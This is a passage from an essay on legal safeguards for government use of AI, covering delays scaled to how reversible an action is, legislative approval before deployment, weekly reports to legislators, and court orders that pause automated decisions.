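A legal delay should be long enough for objectors to get a court ruling before the damage becomes permanent. In the earlier example of a city that wants to demolish a market, the residents and the judge needed 80 days in all, so the law should make the city wait at least that long. If AI cut the residents' preparation from 40 days to 10, 50 days would be enough. A change to the market's opening hours would need almost no delay, because a court could reverse it later.

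American law already varies its delays, but mostly by how important an action is. Major regulations wait longer than others before taking effect, and NEPA requires a full study only for projects with significant environmental effects. But the most important actions are not always the hardest to reverse. After a change to a billion-dollar grant programme, a later government can usually repay the money, whereas a small wetland is hard to restore once it has been filled in, even though most people would consider that a minor matter.

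An agency could evade the rule by calling a permanent act reversible, splitting a large project into small ones, or starting work before telling anyone. Officials bought many of the detention warehouses out of public view, and some towns learned of the plans only afterwards. The waiting period should therefore start when the agency publishes its plan, and the agency should not be able to spend money on the project until the period ends. Someone outside the agency should decide how reversible the act is.

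Waiting can also cause permanent damage. Mechanick mentions controlled burns, the small fires foresters set to prevent large ones. Wildfires have destroyed forests while agencies were still completing the required procedures. Opponents can also use delays to make a project too expensive. A good rule would set a short delay, or none, where waiting is more dangerous than acting.

### Legislative approval before deployment

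Legislatures could require ministries to get their approval before using AI for certain tasks, such as choosing whom to detain. Supporters of a system would then have to pass a law to allow it, whereas the executive can usually act first and leave opponents to pass a law to stop it.

Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that AI carries out "acts of rule" when it allocates welfare or determines legal status, so governments need lawful authorisation that the public has taken part in. Practical experience with prior approval is limited. San Francisco has required its city legislators to approve surveillance technology since 2019, although voters loosened the rule for the police in 2024. Most proposals for prior approval concern companies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), for example, examines a licensing scheme for AI developers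 modelled on aircraft certification. An executive agency would issue the licences, so the scheme would do little to restrain the executive.

Ministries will also replace their models often, and a legislature can't vote on every version. Caputo suggests requiring a new procedure when an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. A ministry could test for this by running 100,000 old benefit claims through the new version. If 3,000 results changed, the update would have changed policy. The legislature should know about even 100 changed results if they all belonged to members of one ethnic group.

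A ministry could avoid the need for prior approval by describing its system as advising an official, as American agencies can already do to keep a tool out of the stricter "high-impact" class. Ministers could also include the approval in a budget that legislators can't realistically reject. Prior approval offers almost no protection against a leader with a disciplined majority, like the one Orbán had.

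Requiring a legislative vote before agencies use AI for a task could hold up useful software for years, so the list of tasks that need one should be short. Detention, mass surveillance, prosecution and the use of force belong on it because mistakes or abuse there do the most damage, while translation and document search can be left off. A legislature could approve cyber defence systems in advance, within fixed limits, because attacks may leave no time for a vote.

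### Automatic reports to legislators

Legislators can't object to something they don't know about. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants presidents to explain each emergency when they declare or renew it and to report every six months on how they have used it. Its fact sheet, *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, proposes applying the same renewal requirements to the more than forty emergencies already in force. With one renewal and two progress reports each, forty emergencies would produce about 120 documents a year.

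AI makes it easy to pad written reports, so a ministry could bury the one important sentence in 500 pages. Reports would be more useful if the ministry's software sent legislators the same set of figures every week, such as how many people the ministry had detained, how many benefits it had stopped and how many of these decisions officials had reversed. Legislators could then quickly see a sudden rise and ask about it.

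Agencies will probably omit information if nobody penalises them, as many did when reporting safeguards in the US inventory of AI uses. A committee run by the leader's party may also ignore a worrying figure. The opposition should therefore receive the same data at the same time, and the public should see as much of it as security and privacy allow. Legislators can also misuse their access to this data, for instance by pressing an agency to drop a case against a donor. Giving them totals instead of individual files would reduce this risk, though auditors would still need to see the files.

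### Court orders that pause automated action

A judge who suspects that a system is acting unlawfully may need to pause it before deciding the whole case. If the system wrongly cuts off 1,000 people's benefits a day, pausing it after ten days leaves 10,000 people owed compensation, compared with 365,000 if it runs until a ruling a year later.

Courts already pause government action this way, as one did in the Maryland warehouse case. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Judge Brendan Hurson first issued a temporary order and then a longer one, with an exception for security and repairs. Software could make such orders easier to carry out, because a ministry can switch off one function within minutes. A system built to follow court rulings would stop even if a minister were reluctant to comply.

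A judge also needs to know whom to order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that governments register each AI agent and set limits on what it may decide. The agent would refer any decision outside those limits to a named officer before acting, so the court would have a responsible person to question. This would work poorly if the officer received thousands of cases a day, because people with that many cases tend to approve whatever arrives.

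The government could evade a court-ordered pause by moving the same work to another system or by having officials act on the list the software had already produced. A court order should therefore forbid the action itself, whether people or software carry it out. In 2025 the US Supreme Court sharply limited judges' power to protect people who haven't sued. If twelve people challenge a system that handles 200,000 claims, a judge may be able to pause it only for those twelve, unless they sue on behalf of everyone affected.

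Easier pauses would also give more power to individual judges. Mechanick complains that people who sue the government can pick a court where they expect a sympathetic judge, so a few extreme judges can hold up national policy. Assigning cases at random would make it harder to pick a judge, and a quick appeal would limit the harm from a bad order.

Stopping a system can also hurt the people it serves. If a judge switches off pension payment software because it wrongly rejects some applicants, nobody gets paid. The judge should specify in the order what happens to each case in the meantime. For example, existing payments could continue while the ministry makes no new refusals.
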